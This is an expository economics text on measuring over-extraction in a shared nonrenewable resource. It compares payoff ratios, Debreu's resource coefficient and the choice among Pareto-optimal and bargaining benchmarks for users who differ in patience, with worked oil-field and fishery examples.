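The ratio of joint to Nash payoffs behaves oddly under the original power function, even for σ below 1, where a payoff of zero means getting no oil at all. At σ = 0.99, the joint plan raises the two users' payoffs by only 0.3 percent, although they would give up 27 percent of the reserve to have it. At σ = 2, all payoffs are negative and the ratio is 0.89, which could be misread as cooperation making the users worse off.

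A payoff ratio makes sense when the quantity has a natural unit and a natural zero. Gonczarowski and Segev give the example of traffic, where Roughgarden and Tardos proved that total driving time in equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum for a large class of road networks. A minute is the same length for every driver, and zero minutes means no time spent driving. Rent from a pasture also has a natural unit and zero, so it made sense to say earlier that two herdsmen who decide separately earn 89 percent of the largest rent they could share.

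Even with good units, the price of anarchy penalizes unequal plans along with wasteful ones, because the usual optimum is the plan with the largest sum of payoffs. *How to measure efficiency? (2007)* points out that Pareto-optimal outcomes can therefore get bad scores. In the extraction game, for example, suppose two users with σ = 0.75 follow a joint plan that gives one of them 99 percent of the output. The plan wastes nothing, but the best possible sum of payoffs is 1.28 times the plan's sum, a worse score than the equilibrium's 1.14.

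Gonczarowski and Segev's own measure is a difference instead of a ratio. It first rescales each person's utility so that the distance between their best and worst outcomes on the Pareto frontier is 1. They define it for a finite list of alternatives, but the same arithmetic works for our two users with σ = 0.75. Each user can get anything from nothing to the whole reserve on the frontier. After rescaling, the joint plan is worth 0.84 to each user and the equilibrium 0.74, a loss of 0.10. The measure doesn't work with logarithmic utility, because a user's payoff falls without limit as their share approaches zero, which makes the distance between the best and worst outcomes infinite.

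### The resource equivalent

An older approach avoids comparing utilities by measuring inefficiency in units of resources. Debreu's *The Coefficient of Resource Utilization* (1951) measures the "dead loss" in an economy that is not at a Pareto optimum. The coefficient is the smallest fraction of the available resources that could keep everyone as well off as they are now. A coefficient of 0.9 means an inefficiency of 10 percent (*Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States*, 2024).

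For a shared reserve, the resource equivalent is the fraction φ of the initial stock that would give users their Nash payoffs under joint management. Take logarithmic utility first. Under the joint plan, extraction is proportional to the stock, so cutting the initial stock to φx₀ multiplies each user's extraction by φ at every date. That changes his payoff by (ln φ)/r. To bring him down to his Nash payoff, this must cancel the gain from cooperation:

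(ln φ)/r = −(N − 1 − ln N)/r

The discount rate drops out, which leaves

φ = N · e^(−(N−1))

For two users this is 2/e, or 0.74. For five it is 0.09.

The two firms would thus do as well with 74 million barrels and an agreement as with 100 million barrels and no agreement, so they should be willing to give up as much as 26 million barrels to get one. Making up for the lack of an agreement would take an extra 36 million barrels, for a total of 136 million in the ground. Five firms would give up as much as 91 million of their 100 million barrels for an agreement. The value of an agreement should be quoted in barrels unless payoffs are already in money.

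With power utility, cutting the stock to φx₀ multiplies the joint payoff by φ^(1−σ). For two users with σ = 0.75, the joint payoff is 1.14 times the Nash payoff, so the joint payoff from the smaller stock equals the Nash payoff from the full stock when φ^0.25 = 1/1.14 = 0.877, or φ = 0.59. The agreement therefore raises the payoff by 14 percent, which is worth 41 percent of the reserve. The two figures for the same gain differ because utility is so flat at σ = 0.75 that a 14 percent rise in payoff requires a 69 percent rise in consumption at every date.

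The resource equivalent does not change if we count in litres or add a constant to utility, because it depends only on whether users are equally satisfied in two situations. Li, Zenou and Zhou (2026), in *When Do Markets Work?*, compare Debreu's coefficient with a loss in weighted utility, in a market where people's consumption affects their neighbours. Only the coefficient stays the same when utility is rescaled. They also prove that, with logarithmic utility, minus the logarithm of the coefficient is the smallest utility loss that any choice of weights can produce. The same relation holds in the extraction game once we allow for discounting. Minus the logarithm of 0.736 is 0.307, and dividing by 0.05 to account for discounting gives the loss of 6.1 per firm.

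Calculating φ requires σ, which is hard to observe, whereas anybody with production records can estimate a depletion rate. φ also measures only the users' satisfaction, so a φ of 0.74 does not mean that 74 percent of the oil remains. And if removing a quarter of an aquifer's water lowers the water level and makes the rest more expensive to pump, the fraction no longer measures quantity alone.

### When the measures disagree

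The table gives all the measures for a reserve of 100 million barrels and a discount rate of 5 percent. Payoffs are per user, with oil in millions of barrels.

| | N = 2, σ = 0.75 | N = 2, σ = 1 | N = 2, σ = 2 | N = 5, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction ratio | 3 | 2 | 1.33 | 5 |
| Half-life, Nash / joint (years) | 3.5 / 10.4 | 6.9 / 13.9 | 20.8 / 27.7 | 2.8 / 13.9 |
| Stock gap after ten years (million barrels) | 38 | 24 | 6 | 52 |
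| Payoff difference | 9.9 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 48 |
| Payoff ratio, joint / Nash | 1.14 | Depends on the unit | 0.89 | Depends on the unit |
| Resource equivalent | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.09 |

In these four cases the extraction ratio, the stock gap and the resource equivalent rank the gaps in the same order, but they don't always. Four users with σ = 1.5 have an extraction ratio of exactly 2, the same as two users with logarithmic utility, but their resource equivalent is 0.5 instead of 0.74. The same proportional increase in extraction is therefore as bad as losing half the reserve for the four users, and about a quarter of it for the two. In a more extreme example, two users with σ = 0.51 have an extraction ratio of 51 and a resource equivalent of 0.07, while five users with logarithmic utility have a ratio of 5 and a resource equivalent of 0.09. The first group's extraction ratio is about ten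 times higher, yet both groups would give up nearly the same share of the reserve for an agreement.

Debreu's definition is also convenient when users differ, because nobody has to choose a joint plan first. In the equilibrium between the orchard owner and the vegetable grower, each gets a payoff of 60. They could get the same payoffs from as little as 100 of the 120 units of water, with 60 going to the vegetable grower this season and 40 to the orchard owner next season, when each unit earns her 1.5. That is a resource equivalent of 0.83, so the farmers waste the equivalent of a sixth of their aquifer. This holds whichever plan they might have agreed on, though how much too fast they pump still depends on the plan.

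## How much does the gap depend on the Pareto optimum chosen?

The gap depends on the Pareto optimum chosen when users differ in patience, because different optima then deplete the resource at different rates. Suppose two firms with logarithmic utility share an oil field, and one discounts at 2 percent a year and the other at 10 percent. Without an agreement, they deplete the field at 12 percent a year. Pareto-optimal plans deplete it at anywhere from 2 to 10 percent a year, so the firms extract between 1.2 and 6 times as fast as under an optimal plan. If the users were identical, all the optima would have the same depletion rate and the ratio would be a single number.

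### Patient users get less without an agreement

The earlier calculation for logarithmic utility still works when discount rates differ. Rivals affect a user's payoff but not his choice of extraction rate. User i extracts the fraction rᵢ of the remaining stock, so the group's depletion rate is the sum of the users' discount rates.

In a field of 100 million barrels, the patient firm starts by extracting 2 million barrels a year and the impatient firm 10 million. Both draw on the same shrinking stock, so the impatient firm always extracts five times as much as the patient firm and ends up with 83 million barrels in total. The patient firm gets less oil even in the distant future, which it values far more than the impatient firm does.

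Mitra and Sorger proved a similar result for two players who choose once per period and have the same σ, between 0 and 1. If the players take the fractions A₁ and A₂ of the stock in each period and have discount factors ρ₁ and ρ₂, the equilibrium satisfies

(1 − A₁)/ρ₁ = (1 − A₂)/ρ₂

The more patient player has the higher ρ and therefore the higher 1 − A, so she takes less. Mitra and Sorger write that "patience is not a virtue" in this game. With σ = 0.5 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.90, the patient player takes 22.5 percent of the stock per period and the impatient player 28.9 percent.

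Mitra and Sorger showed that if either player becomes more patient, the two together take a smaller fraction of the stock, and more of it remains at every later date. In the example, if the impatient player's discount factor rises from 0.90 to 0.95, he takes 22.1 percent of the stock, the other player cuts back to 19.6 percent, and their combined extraction falls from 51 to 42 percent.

Both results assume that the players have the same σ. The continuous-time game has a simple solution even when σ differs. If user i's rivals deplete the stock at the combined rate mᵢ, his best reply is to extract the fraction [rᵢ + (1 − σᵢ)mᵢ]/σᵢ, as before. Solving these equations together gives the group's depletion rate:

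R = (r₁ + … + r_N) / [1 − (1 − σ₁) − … − (1 − σ_N)]

User i extracts the fraction rᵢ + (1 − σᵢ)R. Long, Shimomura and Takahashi (1997) showed in *Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games* that this equilibrium exists for σ between 0 and 1 if the terms 1 − σᵢ add up to less than 1. For identical users, this condition becomes σ > (N − 1)/N.

When all users have the same σ, the formula implies that the less patient of any two users takes a larger fraction of the stock, by exactly the difference in their discount rates. When σ differs, the more patient user may take more. De-Paz and colleagues worked out when this happens for two users. Suppose one user has a discount rate of 4 percent and σ = 0.6, and the other has a discount rate of 6 percent and σ = 0.9. The first takes 12 percent of the stock a year and the second takes 8 percent. The first user is more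 patient but minds uneven consumption less, so competition speeds up her extraction more.

### Finding all the Pareto optima

Now suppose that the users sign a contract at the start that fixes everybody's extraction at every future date. (They may later want to revise it, which is a separate problem.) We can find all the Pareto-optimal contracts by maximizing a weighted sum of the users' payoffs,

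λ₁J₁ + λ₂J₂ + … + λ_N J_N

where Jᵢ is user i's payoff and λᵢ is his Pareto weight. Each set of weights gives one plan, and varying the weights gives the others.

Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005) explain in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* why this method misses no Pareto optimum. Their group shares a new supply of goods at every moment, but the argument also works for a stock of oil. If two plans are feasible, the plan halfway between them is feasible too. Because each extra barrel adds less utility than the one before, the halfway plan gives every user at least the average of his payoffs under the other two. The outer edge of the set of payoffs the group can reach, the Pareto frontier, therefore never curves inward. For two users, we can draw a straight line that touches the frontier at any chosen point without cutting through the set. The slope of that line gives the weights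 for which the plan at that point is best.

Heal and Millner (2013), in *Discounting under Disagreement*, apply the same method to a group that draws on a common stock, including one that does not regrow. For such a stock, the best plan satisfies

λᵢ · e^(−rᵢt) · uᵢ′(cᵢ) = p

for every user i at every date t. The left-hand side is the value of one more barrel to user i at date t, after discounting and weighting. If this value differed between two users or two dates, the planner could raise the weighted sum by moving a barrel from one to the other. The constant p is therefore the value of an extra barrel in the ground. It does not change over time because a barrel left in the ground remains one barrel.

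With power utility, marginal utility is cᵢ^(−σᵢ). For the left-hand side to stay constant, user i's consumption must fall at the rate rᵢ/σᵢ, which is the rate he would choose as the sole owner of a reserve. The weights affect how much he consumes but not how quickly his consumption declines.

Every Pareto-optimal plan thus amounts to dividing the reserve at the start and letting each user manage his own part. If user i's share of the initial stock is sᵢ, he begins by extracting sᵢx₀ · rᵢ/σᵢ. (De-Paz and colleagues note that users could carry out such a plan by actually splitting the stock, provided that nobody can undo the split.) Adding up everybody's extraction and dividing by x₀ gives the group's initial depletion rate:

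s₁r₁/σ₁ + s₂r₂/σ₂ + … + s_N r_N/σ_N

This is an average of the rates that the users would choose as sole owners, weighted by their shares of the oil. A plan that gives more to users with a high rᵢ/σᵢ depletes the reserve faster.

With logarithmic utility, the link between weights and shares is simple. A user who manages the share sᵢ by himself gets the payoff

[ln(rᵢsᵢx₀) − 1] / rᵢ

A small increase in his share raises this payoff by 1/(rᵢsᵢ) per unit of share. The planner should move oil towards the user for whom λᵢ/(rᵢsᵢ) is highest until this quantity is the same for everyone. Each user's share is therefore proportional to λᵢ/rᵢ. For a given weight, a patient user gets more oil, because later consumption counts for more in his payoff. With equal weights, for instance, the firm that discounts at 2 percent would get five times as much oil as the firm that discounts at 10 percent, the reverse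 of what happens in equilibrium.

### How wide the range is

The two firms deplete the field at 12 percent a year in equilibrium. If the patient firm's share is s, a Pareto-optimal plan starts at 2s + 10(1 − s) percent a year. The table shows how the comparison changes with s, for a field of 100 million barrels and weights that add up to 1.

| Patient firm's share of the oil | Patient firm's Pareto weight | Initial depletion rate under the plan (% a year) | Extraction ratio | Oil left after ten years (million barrels) |
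|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 1.2 | 37 |
| One sixth | 0.04 | 8.7 | 1.4 | 44 |
| One quarter | 0.06 | 8 | 1.5 | 48 |
| One half | 0.17 | 6 | 2 | 59 |
| Three quarters | 0.38 | 4 | 3 | 71 |
| Five sixths | 0.50 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 74 |
| All | 1 | 2 | 6 | 82 |

The gap in remaining stock after ten years also depends heavily on the plan. The equilibrium leaves 30 million barrels, and the gap is 7 million barrels for the plan at the top of the table and 52 million for the one at the bottom.

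The highest ratio is five times the lowest. Among identical firms with logarithmic utility, the number of firms would have to rise from two to ten to increase the ratio fivefold. Raising the patient firm's share from zero to one half adds only 0.8 to the ratio, while raising it from one half to one adds 4. An analyst who is unsure which plan is right will therefore be least certain of the ratio when the right plan might favour the patient firm.

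In the second row, each firm gets the same total amount of oil as in equilibrium. Both are still better off under the plan, because each consumes its oil at the pace it prefers. The ratio of 1.4 measures over-extraction when the division of the oil stays the same. The larger ratios further down the table also reflect a transfer of oil to the firm that would use it more slowly.

For any group with logarithmic utility, the ratio is lowest when the least patient user gets everything and highest when the most patient user does. The highest ratio divided by the lowest equals the highest discount rate divided by the lowest. Adding users with discount rates between these two raises both ratios by the same factor. A third firm that discounts at 5 percent would raise the equilibrium depletion rate to 17 percent a year, and the ratio would run from 1.7 to 8.5.

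The range becomes much wider if one user hardly discounts. If the patient firm's discount rate were 0.1 percent instead of 2 percent, the ratio would run from 1.01 to 101. Mitra and Sorger found that their game has an equilibrium even when only one player discounts. The ratio then has no upper limit, because plans can give nearly everything to the player who does not discount.

Differences in patience of this size are plausible. Gollier and Zeckhauser cite a 2001 study by Warner and Pleeter that found individual discount rates varied between 0 and 70 percent a year. A range of 2 to 10 percent is modest by comparison, although firms that can borrow at similar interest rates may differ less than individuals do.

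### Joint plans slow down over time

In equilibrium, the two firms extract 12 percent of the remaining oil every year. Under a Pareto-optimal plan for the same firms, the depletion rate falls over time. If the plan splits the field equally, the impatient firm uses up its half quickly, so the patient firm's share of the remaining oil grows, reaching 98 percent after fifty years. The depletion rate therefore falls from 6 percent at the start to 4.5 percent after ten years and 2.7 percent after thirty.

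At first, the impatient firm extracts 5 million barrels a year and the patient firm 1 million. After about 20 years, the patient firm extracts more than the impatient one, which never happens in equilibrium.

The extraction ratio uses the depletion rates at the initial stock because the ratio between the two rates can change over time. For the equal split, it would be 2.7 after ten years and 4.5 after thirty, although neither the firms nor the plan has changed. For identical users, the date made no difference.

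One might try to simplify the problem by replacing the two firms with a single imaginary owner who has an average discount rate. Gollier and Zeckhauser showed that a group that shares goods efficiently behaves as if it had its own discount rate, a weighted mean of its members' rates. With logarithmic utility, the weights are the members' shares of current consumption. Under the equal split, the impatient firm initially consumes five of every six barrels, so the group's discount rate starts at 8.7 percent.

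But a single owner who always discounted at 8.7 percent would extract 8.7 percent of the stock a year, whereas the plan extracts 6 percent. With this imaginary owner as the benchmark, the extraction ratio would be 1.4 instead of 2. The shortcut fails because the group's discount rate changes over time. Heal and Millner proved that it falls towards the lowest rate in the group as the more patient members consume a growing share of the total. A planner who anticipates this saves more from the start.

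### Which differences matter

The benchmark's depletion rate depends on the Pareto optimum chosen only if users differ in rᵢ/σᵢ. If all users have the same rᵢ/σᵢ, each would deplete a private reserve at the same rate, so the average rate is the same however they divide the oil. Total extraction then follows the same path under every Pareto optimum, and the weights determine only each user's share.

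Users can therefore differ in many ways without making the ratio ambiguous. One firm may have utility 10 ln c and the other ln c. One may claim a larger share of the oil because it discovered the field, owns most of the land above it or employs more people. If the firms have the same rᵢ/σᵢ, disagreement over how to divide the oil does not affect how much too fast they extract it.

If rᵢ/σᵢ differs between firms, these other differences matter indirectly. If the patient firm has a stronger claim and the contract respects it, depletion under the benchmark is slower. The scale of utility also matters when a plan is described by its weights, because multiplying one firm's utility by 10 has the same effect on the joint plan as multiplying its weight by 10. Shares of the oil do not depend on this scale, so they describe a benchmark more clearly.

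The table gives the range of the extraction ratio for several pairs of users. A private owner's rate is rᵢ/σᵢ.

| First user | Second user | Equilibrium depletion rate (% a year) | Private owners' rates (% a year) | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 5%, σ = 1 | r = 5%, σ = 1 | 10 | 5 and 5 | 2 |
| r = 4%, σ = 0.8 | r = 6%, σ = 1.2 | 10 | 5 and 5 | 2 |
| r = 4%, σ = 1 | r = 6%, σ = 1 | 10 | 4 and 6 | 1.7 to 2.5 |
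| r = 5%, σ = 0.75 | r = 5%, σ = 1.5 | 8 | 6.7 and 3.3 | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| r = 2%, σ = 1 | r = 10%, σ = 1 | 12 | 2 and 10 | 1.2 to 6 |

In the second row, the second user is less patient, which makes him want to consume early, but he also dislikes uneven consumption more, which makes him want to spread it out. These two differences cancel. In the fourth row, the users are equally patient and the ratio still varies by a factor of two, so equal discount rates are not enough to make the benchmark unique.

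The orchard owner and the vegetable grower differed in how much they valued water next season relative to this season, which has the same effect as a difference in discount rates. If the orchard earned twice as much per unit of water in both seasons, the list of Pareto-optimal contracts would not change. More detailed models include other differences between farmers, such as pumping costs, but in a study of the Western La Mancha aquifer in Spain, Chukaeva and colleagues found that differences in time preference were crucial to the measured inefficiency regardless of how else the farmers differed.

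### Why the equilibrium is faster than every joint plan

Although the size of the gap depends on the plan, its direction does not, at least for equilibria with proportional extraction. As with identical users, adding the rivals' rate to user i's best reply gives the group's depletion rate:

R = (rᵢ + mᵢ)/σᵢ

Each user's rivals extract something, so mᵢ is positive and R is greater than rᵢ/σᵢ for every user, including the one with the highest rᵢ/σᵢ. A Pareto-optimal plan starts at an average of these private rates, which cannot exceed the largest of them. The equilibrium therefore depletes the reserve faster than any Pareto optimum.

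The plan's depletion rate also stays below R at later dates, because it is still an average of the same private rates even as the users' shares of the remaining oil change. Every Pareto-optimal plan therefore has more oil in the ground than the equilibrium does at every date after the start.

Long and colleagues proved a related result for a wider class of games. In a resource game of this kind, the equilibrium extraction paths are the same as if each user discounted at rᵢ + mᵢ and committed to a timetable at the start.

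The calculation also gives a minimum extraction ratio, which is 1 + m_k/r_k when user k has the highest private rate. For the two oil firms, this is 1 + 2/10, or 1.2. The minimum is close to 1 when one user is much less patient than all the others combined. With discount rates of 1 and 20 percent, the ratio ranges from 1.05 to 21. Someone who knows only these users' preferences can conclude that they extract too fast, but the excess may be only 5 percent.

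A similar proof works when users choose once per period. In Mitra and Sorger's game, if the rivals of player i take the fraction mᵢ of the stock in each period, the fraction left over in equilibrium is

[ρᵢ(1 − mᵢ)]^(1/σᵢ)

A sole owner with the same preferences would leave a larger share of the stock, ρᵢ^(1/σᵢ), because 1 − mᵢ is less than 1. For the players with σ = 0.5 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.90, sole owners would take 4 and 19 percent of the stock per period. Together the players take 51 percent in equilibrium, which is about 13 times what the first sole owner would take and 2.7 times what the second would.

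### Where the proof stops working

The proof needs an equilibrium in which every user takes a positive, fixed fraction of the stock. As with identical users, no such equilibrium exists if σ is too low. When σ is above 1, differences in patience can also rule it out. For two users with σ = 2 and discount rates of 2 and 10 percent, the formula gives a group depletion rate of 4 percent and an extraction rate of −2 percent for the patient user, which is impossible.

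In this case the impatient user would extract 5 percent of the stock a year even if the patient user took nothing. The patient user's consumption would have to fall at least that quickly, and with σ = 2 her loss of utility would grow faster than her 2 percent discount rate shrinks it. Her payoff is minus infinity whatever fraction she takes, so there is no meaningful equilibrium to compare with a joint plan. When σ = 2 for both users, a meaningful equilibrium requires the higher discount rate to be less than twice the lower one.

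The proof also doesn't cover the two farmers, but for a different reason, which is that the capacity of their wells determined how fast they pumped. In such cases, the equilibrium may deplete the resource exactly as fast as one of the Pareto optima, as it did when compared with the contract that gave the vegetable grower all the water.

The proof also leaves out the equilibria that Long describes in which extraction is not proportional to the stock. A weaker result holds for those in which each user's extraction rises smoothly with the stock and the group eventually uses up the reserve. Extraction in these equilibria starts faster than in the Pareto optimum that divides the oil in the same way, but not necessarily faster than in a plan that gives more of the oil to the less patient users. Whenever a user saves a barrel, the others respond by extracting more, so his consumption falls faster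 than rᵢ/σᵢ. He must therefore start at a higher rate to end up with the same total amount of oil as he would get under a joint plan.

Even this argument fails if the extraction rate changes abruptly when the stock crosses some level, for example because users slow down sharply once half of the reserve is gone. Economists have found such strategies difficult to analyse. *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games* (Jaakkola and Wagener, 2026) provides a condition for checking whether these strategies form an equilibrium in a wide class of games. Checking whether users who follow them always extract faster than under a joint plan would require a separate calculation for each game.

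## Which Pareto optimum should serve as the benchmark?

The two oil firms that discount at 2 and 10 percent a year extract between 1.2 and 6 times as fast as they would under a Pareto-optimal plan, depending on which plan is the benchmark. To get a single ratio, an economist has to choose one plan. Some candidates treat the firms equally in one sense or another, and others start from what both firms would accept. These candidates give ratios from about 1.2 to 3.6. The calculations below all use logarithmic utility and a field of 100 million barrels.

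### Equal weights

The usual benchmark is the plan that maximizes the sum of the users' payoffs, which gives every user the same Pareto weight. Rettieva's survey of games about shared fish stocks, *Cooperation in Bioresource Management Problems*, defines cooperation this way for users who all discount at the same rate. The argument for this benchmark is impartiality, since a unit of utility counts the same whichever user gets it.

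For the two firms, equal weights give the patient firm five sixths of the oil and the impatient firm one sixth. The field loses 3.3 percent in the first year, so the extraction ratio is 3.6.

Both firms start by extracting 1.67 million barrels a year. The impatient firm's output then falls by 10 percent a year and the patient firm's by 2 percent, so after ten years they produce 0.6 million and 1.4 million barrels a year. In total, the impatient firm gets 17 million barrels instead of the 83 million it extracts in equilibrium. This leaves it as badly off as cutting its equilibrium extraction by 80 percent at every date, so it would never sign the agreement. Gråd (2016), in *Misreporting time preferences in the cooperative management of a common fish pool*, describes the same problem in a fishery, where maximizing combined utility drives the less patient country's catch towards zero, and cites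 an earlier study that called such a scheme politically unfeasible.

The effect of equal weights also depends on the units used to measure payoffs. A firm with a constant utility of 1 forever has a payoff of 1/r, which is 50 for the patient firm and 10 for the impatient one. Many economists prefer to multiply each firm's payoff by its discount rate, so that a constant utility of 1 gives every firm a payoff of 1. The rescaled payoff is a weighted average of utility over time. Rescaling doesn't change any firm's decisions, so the equilibrium stays the same.

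The sum to maximize is now 0.02J₁ + 0.10J₂, where J₁ is the patient firm's original payoff and J₂ the impatient firm's. Relative to J₁, J₂ counts five times as much as before. Each firm's share of the oil is proportional to its weight divided by its discount rate, so the shares become equal and the extraction ratio drops from 3.6 to 2.

The benchmark moves because adding the firms' payoffs requires comparing their utilities, and a firm's choices reveal only how it ranks its own extraction paths. The choice of units therefore determines the comparison. Without rescaling, one unit of utility at the start counts equally for both firms, whereas with rescaling, one unit of utility per year forever does. Both are fair readings of "equal weights", so the phrase does not identify a benchmark unless the units are also specified.

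### An equal split of the oil

We can defend the ratio-2 plan without comparing utilities. If a wall in the rock had divided the field into two halves from the beginning, with one firm on each side, each firm would manage its half as a sole owner, and the result would be Pareto optimal. Neither firm would want to swap halves, because both contain 50 million barrels.

An equal split suits people who think the firms have equal rights to the field. If one firm owns more of the land above the field, the same reasoning supports a different fixed split. The split does not depend on what the firms say about their patience, so neither can get more oil by misreporting its patience.

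However, the impatient firm loses under this plan too. Its loss is equivalent to a 39 percent cut in its equilibrium extraction at every date. A government could therefore impose an equal split, or a court might have ordered one before drilling began, but it is a poor description of an agreement that two firms with free access to the field have failed to make.

### What each firm would accept

A plan is individually rational if it gives every user at least his payoff in the Nash equilibrium. To find these plans, compare the two payoffs of user i. In equilibrium he starts by extracting rᵢx₀, and his extraction falls at the group's depletion rate, R. His payoff is

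[ln(rᵢx₀) − R/rᵢ] / rᵢ

Under a Pareto-optimal plan that gives him the share sᵢ of the oil, it is [ln(rᵢsᵢx₀) − 1]/rᵢ, as before. Since R is rᵢ plus his rivals' combined discount rate, mᵢ, his gain from the agreement is

[ln sᵢ + mᵢ/rᵢ] / rᵢ

The gain is zero or more when

sᵢ ≥ e^(−mᵢ/rᵢ)

The impatient firm needs at least e^(−0.2), or 82 percent, of the oil because its only rival has a discount rate of 2 percent. The patient firm needs at least e^(−5), or 0.7 percent. An agreement that both would accept therefore gives the impatient firm between 82 and 99 percent, with an extraction ratio between 1.21 and 1.40. Equal weights and the equal split are both far outside this range.

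The two minimum shares add up to 82.5 percent, which is the resource equivalent for these firms. They can bargain over the other 17.5 million barrels.

The patient firm's minimum share is only 0.7 percent of the oil, although it extracts 17 percent in equilibrium. With that minimum, it would start at about 13,500 barrels a year instead of 2 million, and it would produce less than in equilibrium for 50 years. After 100 years, it would produce 1,800 barrels a year instead of 12. The later gain makes up for the early losses because, with logarithmic utility, each halving of consumption lowers utility by the same amount, however little is left.

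A real firm that could buy oil elsewhere probably wouldn't accept this trade. The impatient firm's minimum is more believable, since that firm gives up some output for only ten years and then gets more than it would have in equilibrium. The upper end of the range, 1.40, depends on that minimum, so it is more reliable than the lower end. If the patient firm insisted on at least its equilibrium 16.7 million barrels, the range would shrink to between 1.38 and 1.40.

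A plan that gives each firm exactly its equilibrium total falls just inside the range. It resembles a common practice in fisheries. An expert meeting on shared fish stocks held by FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, concluded that countries have mainly divided catches according to past catches and where the fish live. For the oil firms, dividing by past extraction gives nearly all of the gain to the patient firm. The impatient firm's gain is equivalent to only a 2 percent increase in its equilibrium extraction.

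### Bargaining solutions

Economists often use the Nash bargaining solution to pick one plan from the individually rational range. It is the feasible plan that maximizes the product of the users' gains over what they would get without an agreement. For a shared resource, this no-agreement outcome, which Nash called the threat point, is usually the Nash equilibrium.

*Transboundary Renewable Resource Management* (Ferrara and Missios, 1996) applies the solution to two countries that divide the profits from a fishery in a single period. If the countries would earn 40 and 20 without an agreement and 100 in total with one, each gets its no-agreement profit plus half of the extra 40, so they receive 60 and 40. The country that would earn more without an agreement therefore gets the larger share.

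The oil firms divide barrels instead of money, so they cannot simply split the gain in half. If the patient firm's share is s, the product of their gains is proportional to

(ln s + 5)(ln(1 − s) + 0.2)

The product is largest when

s(ln s + 5) = (1 − s)(ln(1 − s) + 0.2)

Solving this numerically gives s = 0.06. The impatient firm gets 94 percent of the oil, the field initially loses 9.5 percent a year, and the extraction ratio is 1.26.

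This solution does not depend on the units used to measure each firm's payoff. Multiplying one firm's payoff by its discount rate, or by 10, multiplies the product of the gains by the same number for every plan, so the best plan does not change. Adding a constant to a firm's utility changes its payoff by the same amount with and without an agreement, so its gain stays the same.

Other bargaining rules give similar ratios here. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each firm the same fraction, about 69 percent, of the largest gain it could get without making the other worse off than in equilibrium. The ratio is then 1.27. The generalized Nash solution raises each firm's gain to a power that represents its bargaining strength. If the patient firm's power is twice the impatient firm's, the ratio is 1.29. We can reach any plan in the individually rational range by varying the powers.

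The table compares the candidates. The last two columns give the factor by which a firm would have to multiply its equilibrium extraction at every date to be as well off as under the plan, which avoids comparing utilities. A factor below 1 means the firm is worse off under the plan than in equilibrium.

| Benchmark | Impatient firm's share of the oil | Initial depletion rate (% a year) | Extraction ratio | Patient firm's factor | Impatient firm's factor |
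|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, original payoffs | 16.7% | 3.3 | 3.6 | 124 | 0.20 |
| Equal split, or equal weights on rescaled payoffs | 50% | 6 | 2 | 74 | 0.61 |
| Impatient firm's minimum | 81.9% | 8.5 | 1.40 | 27 | 1 |
| Same totals as in equilibrium | 83.3% | 8.7 | 1.38 | 25 | 1.02 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 93.5% | 9.5 | 1.27 | 9.6 | 1.14 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 94.0% | 9.5 | 1.26 | 8.9 | 1.15 |
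| Patient firm's minimum | 99.3% | 9.9 | 1.21 | 1 | 1.21 |

The Nash bargaining solution puts about 99 percent of the Pareto weight on the impatient firm, and every plan acceptable to both firms gives it at least 96 percent. In *A great fish war model with asymmetric players*, Breton and Keoula (2014) studied cooperation among fishing countries with different discount rates. According to Gråd, they found that cooperation can always benefit every country if the less patient ones get higher weights.

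### When side payments justify maximizing the total

The best argument for equal weights relies on side payments, which are transfers that compensate a user for accepting a plan. With equal weights, the plan maximizes total profit and so leaves the most money to share out. A user who loses from the plan itself can then be paid enough to come out ahead.

When countries want to manage a shared fish stock differently, one usually values the fishery more, perhaps because it discounts future profits less. Gordon Munro, the economist who introduced this kind of bargaining to fisheries economics, explains in a non-technical paper for FAO that this country should manage the stock as it likes and compensate its partner. He calls this the Compensation Principle. The orchard owner who would buy her neighbour's water with unlimited payments was following it. In *Optimal Recovery of a Shared Resource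 Stock*, Kaitala and Pohjola study an arrangement in which one country buys the other out of a depleted fishery.

The payments need not be in cash. Norway and Russia divide the Barents Sea cod and haddock quotas in fixed proportions. A later study that Munro co-wrote for FAO describes how Norway has in effect bought extra cod quota by giving up quota in other species. Russia may also take a substantial part of its quota in Norwegian waters, where the cod are adult and more valuable.

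For the oil firms, the argument works if their payoffs are sums of money. Suppose that one unit of utility were worth a million dollars to either firm at the start. Under the equal-weights plan, the patient firm would then be 241 million dollars better off than in the equilibrium, and the impatient firm 16 million worse off. If the patient firm paid the impatient firm between 16 and 241 million dollars at the start, both would be better off than in the equilibrium. Because both payoffs are measured in dollars, neither could be rescaled without the other.

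Even then, the best plan depends on when one firm pays the other. A dollar paid in ten years is worth 82 cents today to the patient firm but only 37 cents to the impatient one. If the firms could pay each other only in year ten, compensating its partner would cost the patient firm more, and the best plan would leave the impatient firm with 31 percent of the oil instead of 17 percent. The extraction ratio would be 2.7 instead of 3.6.

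If one firm discounts money at 2 percent and the other at 10 percent, the patient firm could lend to the impatient firm at 5 percent and both would gain, so they would keep making such loans until something stopped them. Firms that can borrow and lend freely at 5 percent have no reason to discount profits at any other rate. They then no longer differ in patience, and the choice of benchmark hardly matters. Maximizing total profit at different discount rates therefore makes sense only if the users can pay each other but cannot borrow and lend freely. This may be true of some governments or of poor farmers, but an analyst has to show it in each case.

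The argument fails when payoffs are utilities. The cake-eating game has no money, so the patient firm can compensate its partner only with oil. Giving the partner more oil means moving to a different Pareto optimum with a higher depletion rate, so the plan with the largest sum of utilities has no special status.

### Munro's two countries

Economists had to deal with unequal discount rates once governments began extending their fishing zones to 200 nautical miles in the 1970s, because many fish stocks crossed the new boundaries. Munro's 1979 article on such stocks was the first in fisheries economics to use game theory explicitly, according to *Game Theory and Fisheries* by Grønbæk, Lindroos and colleagues.

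Munro considered two countries that can sign a binding agreement. They maximize a weighted sum of their returns from the fishery,

β × (first country's return) + (1 − β) × (second country's return)

where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 1, the first country's wishes determine how the stock is managed, and if β is 0, the second country's do. The countries choose β by Nash bargaining, with their returns without an agreement as the threat point. In the examples that Munro uses for FAO, neither extreme is possible without side payments, because one of the countries would do better by walking away.

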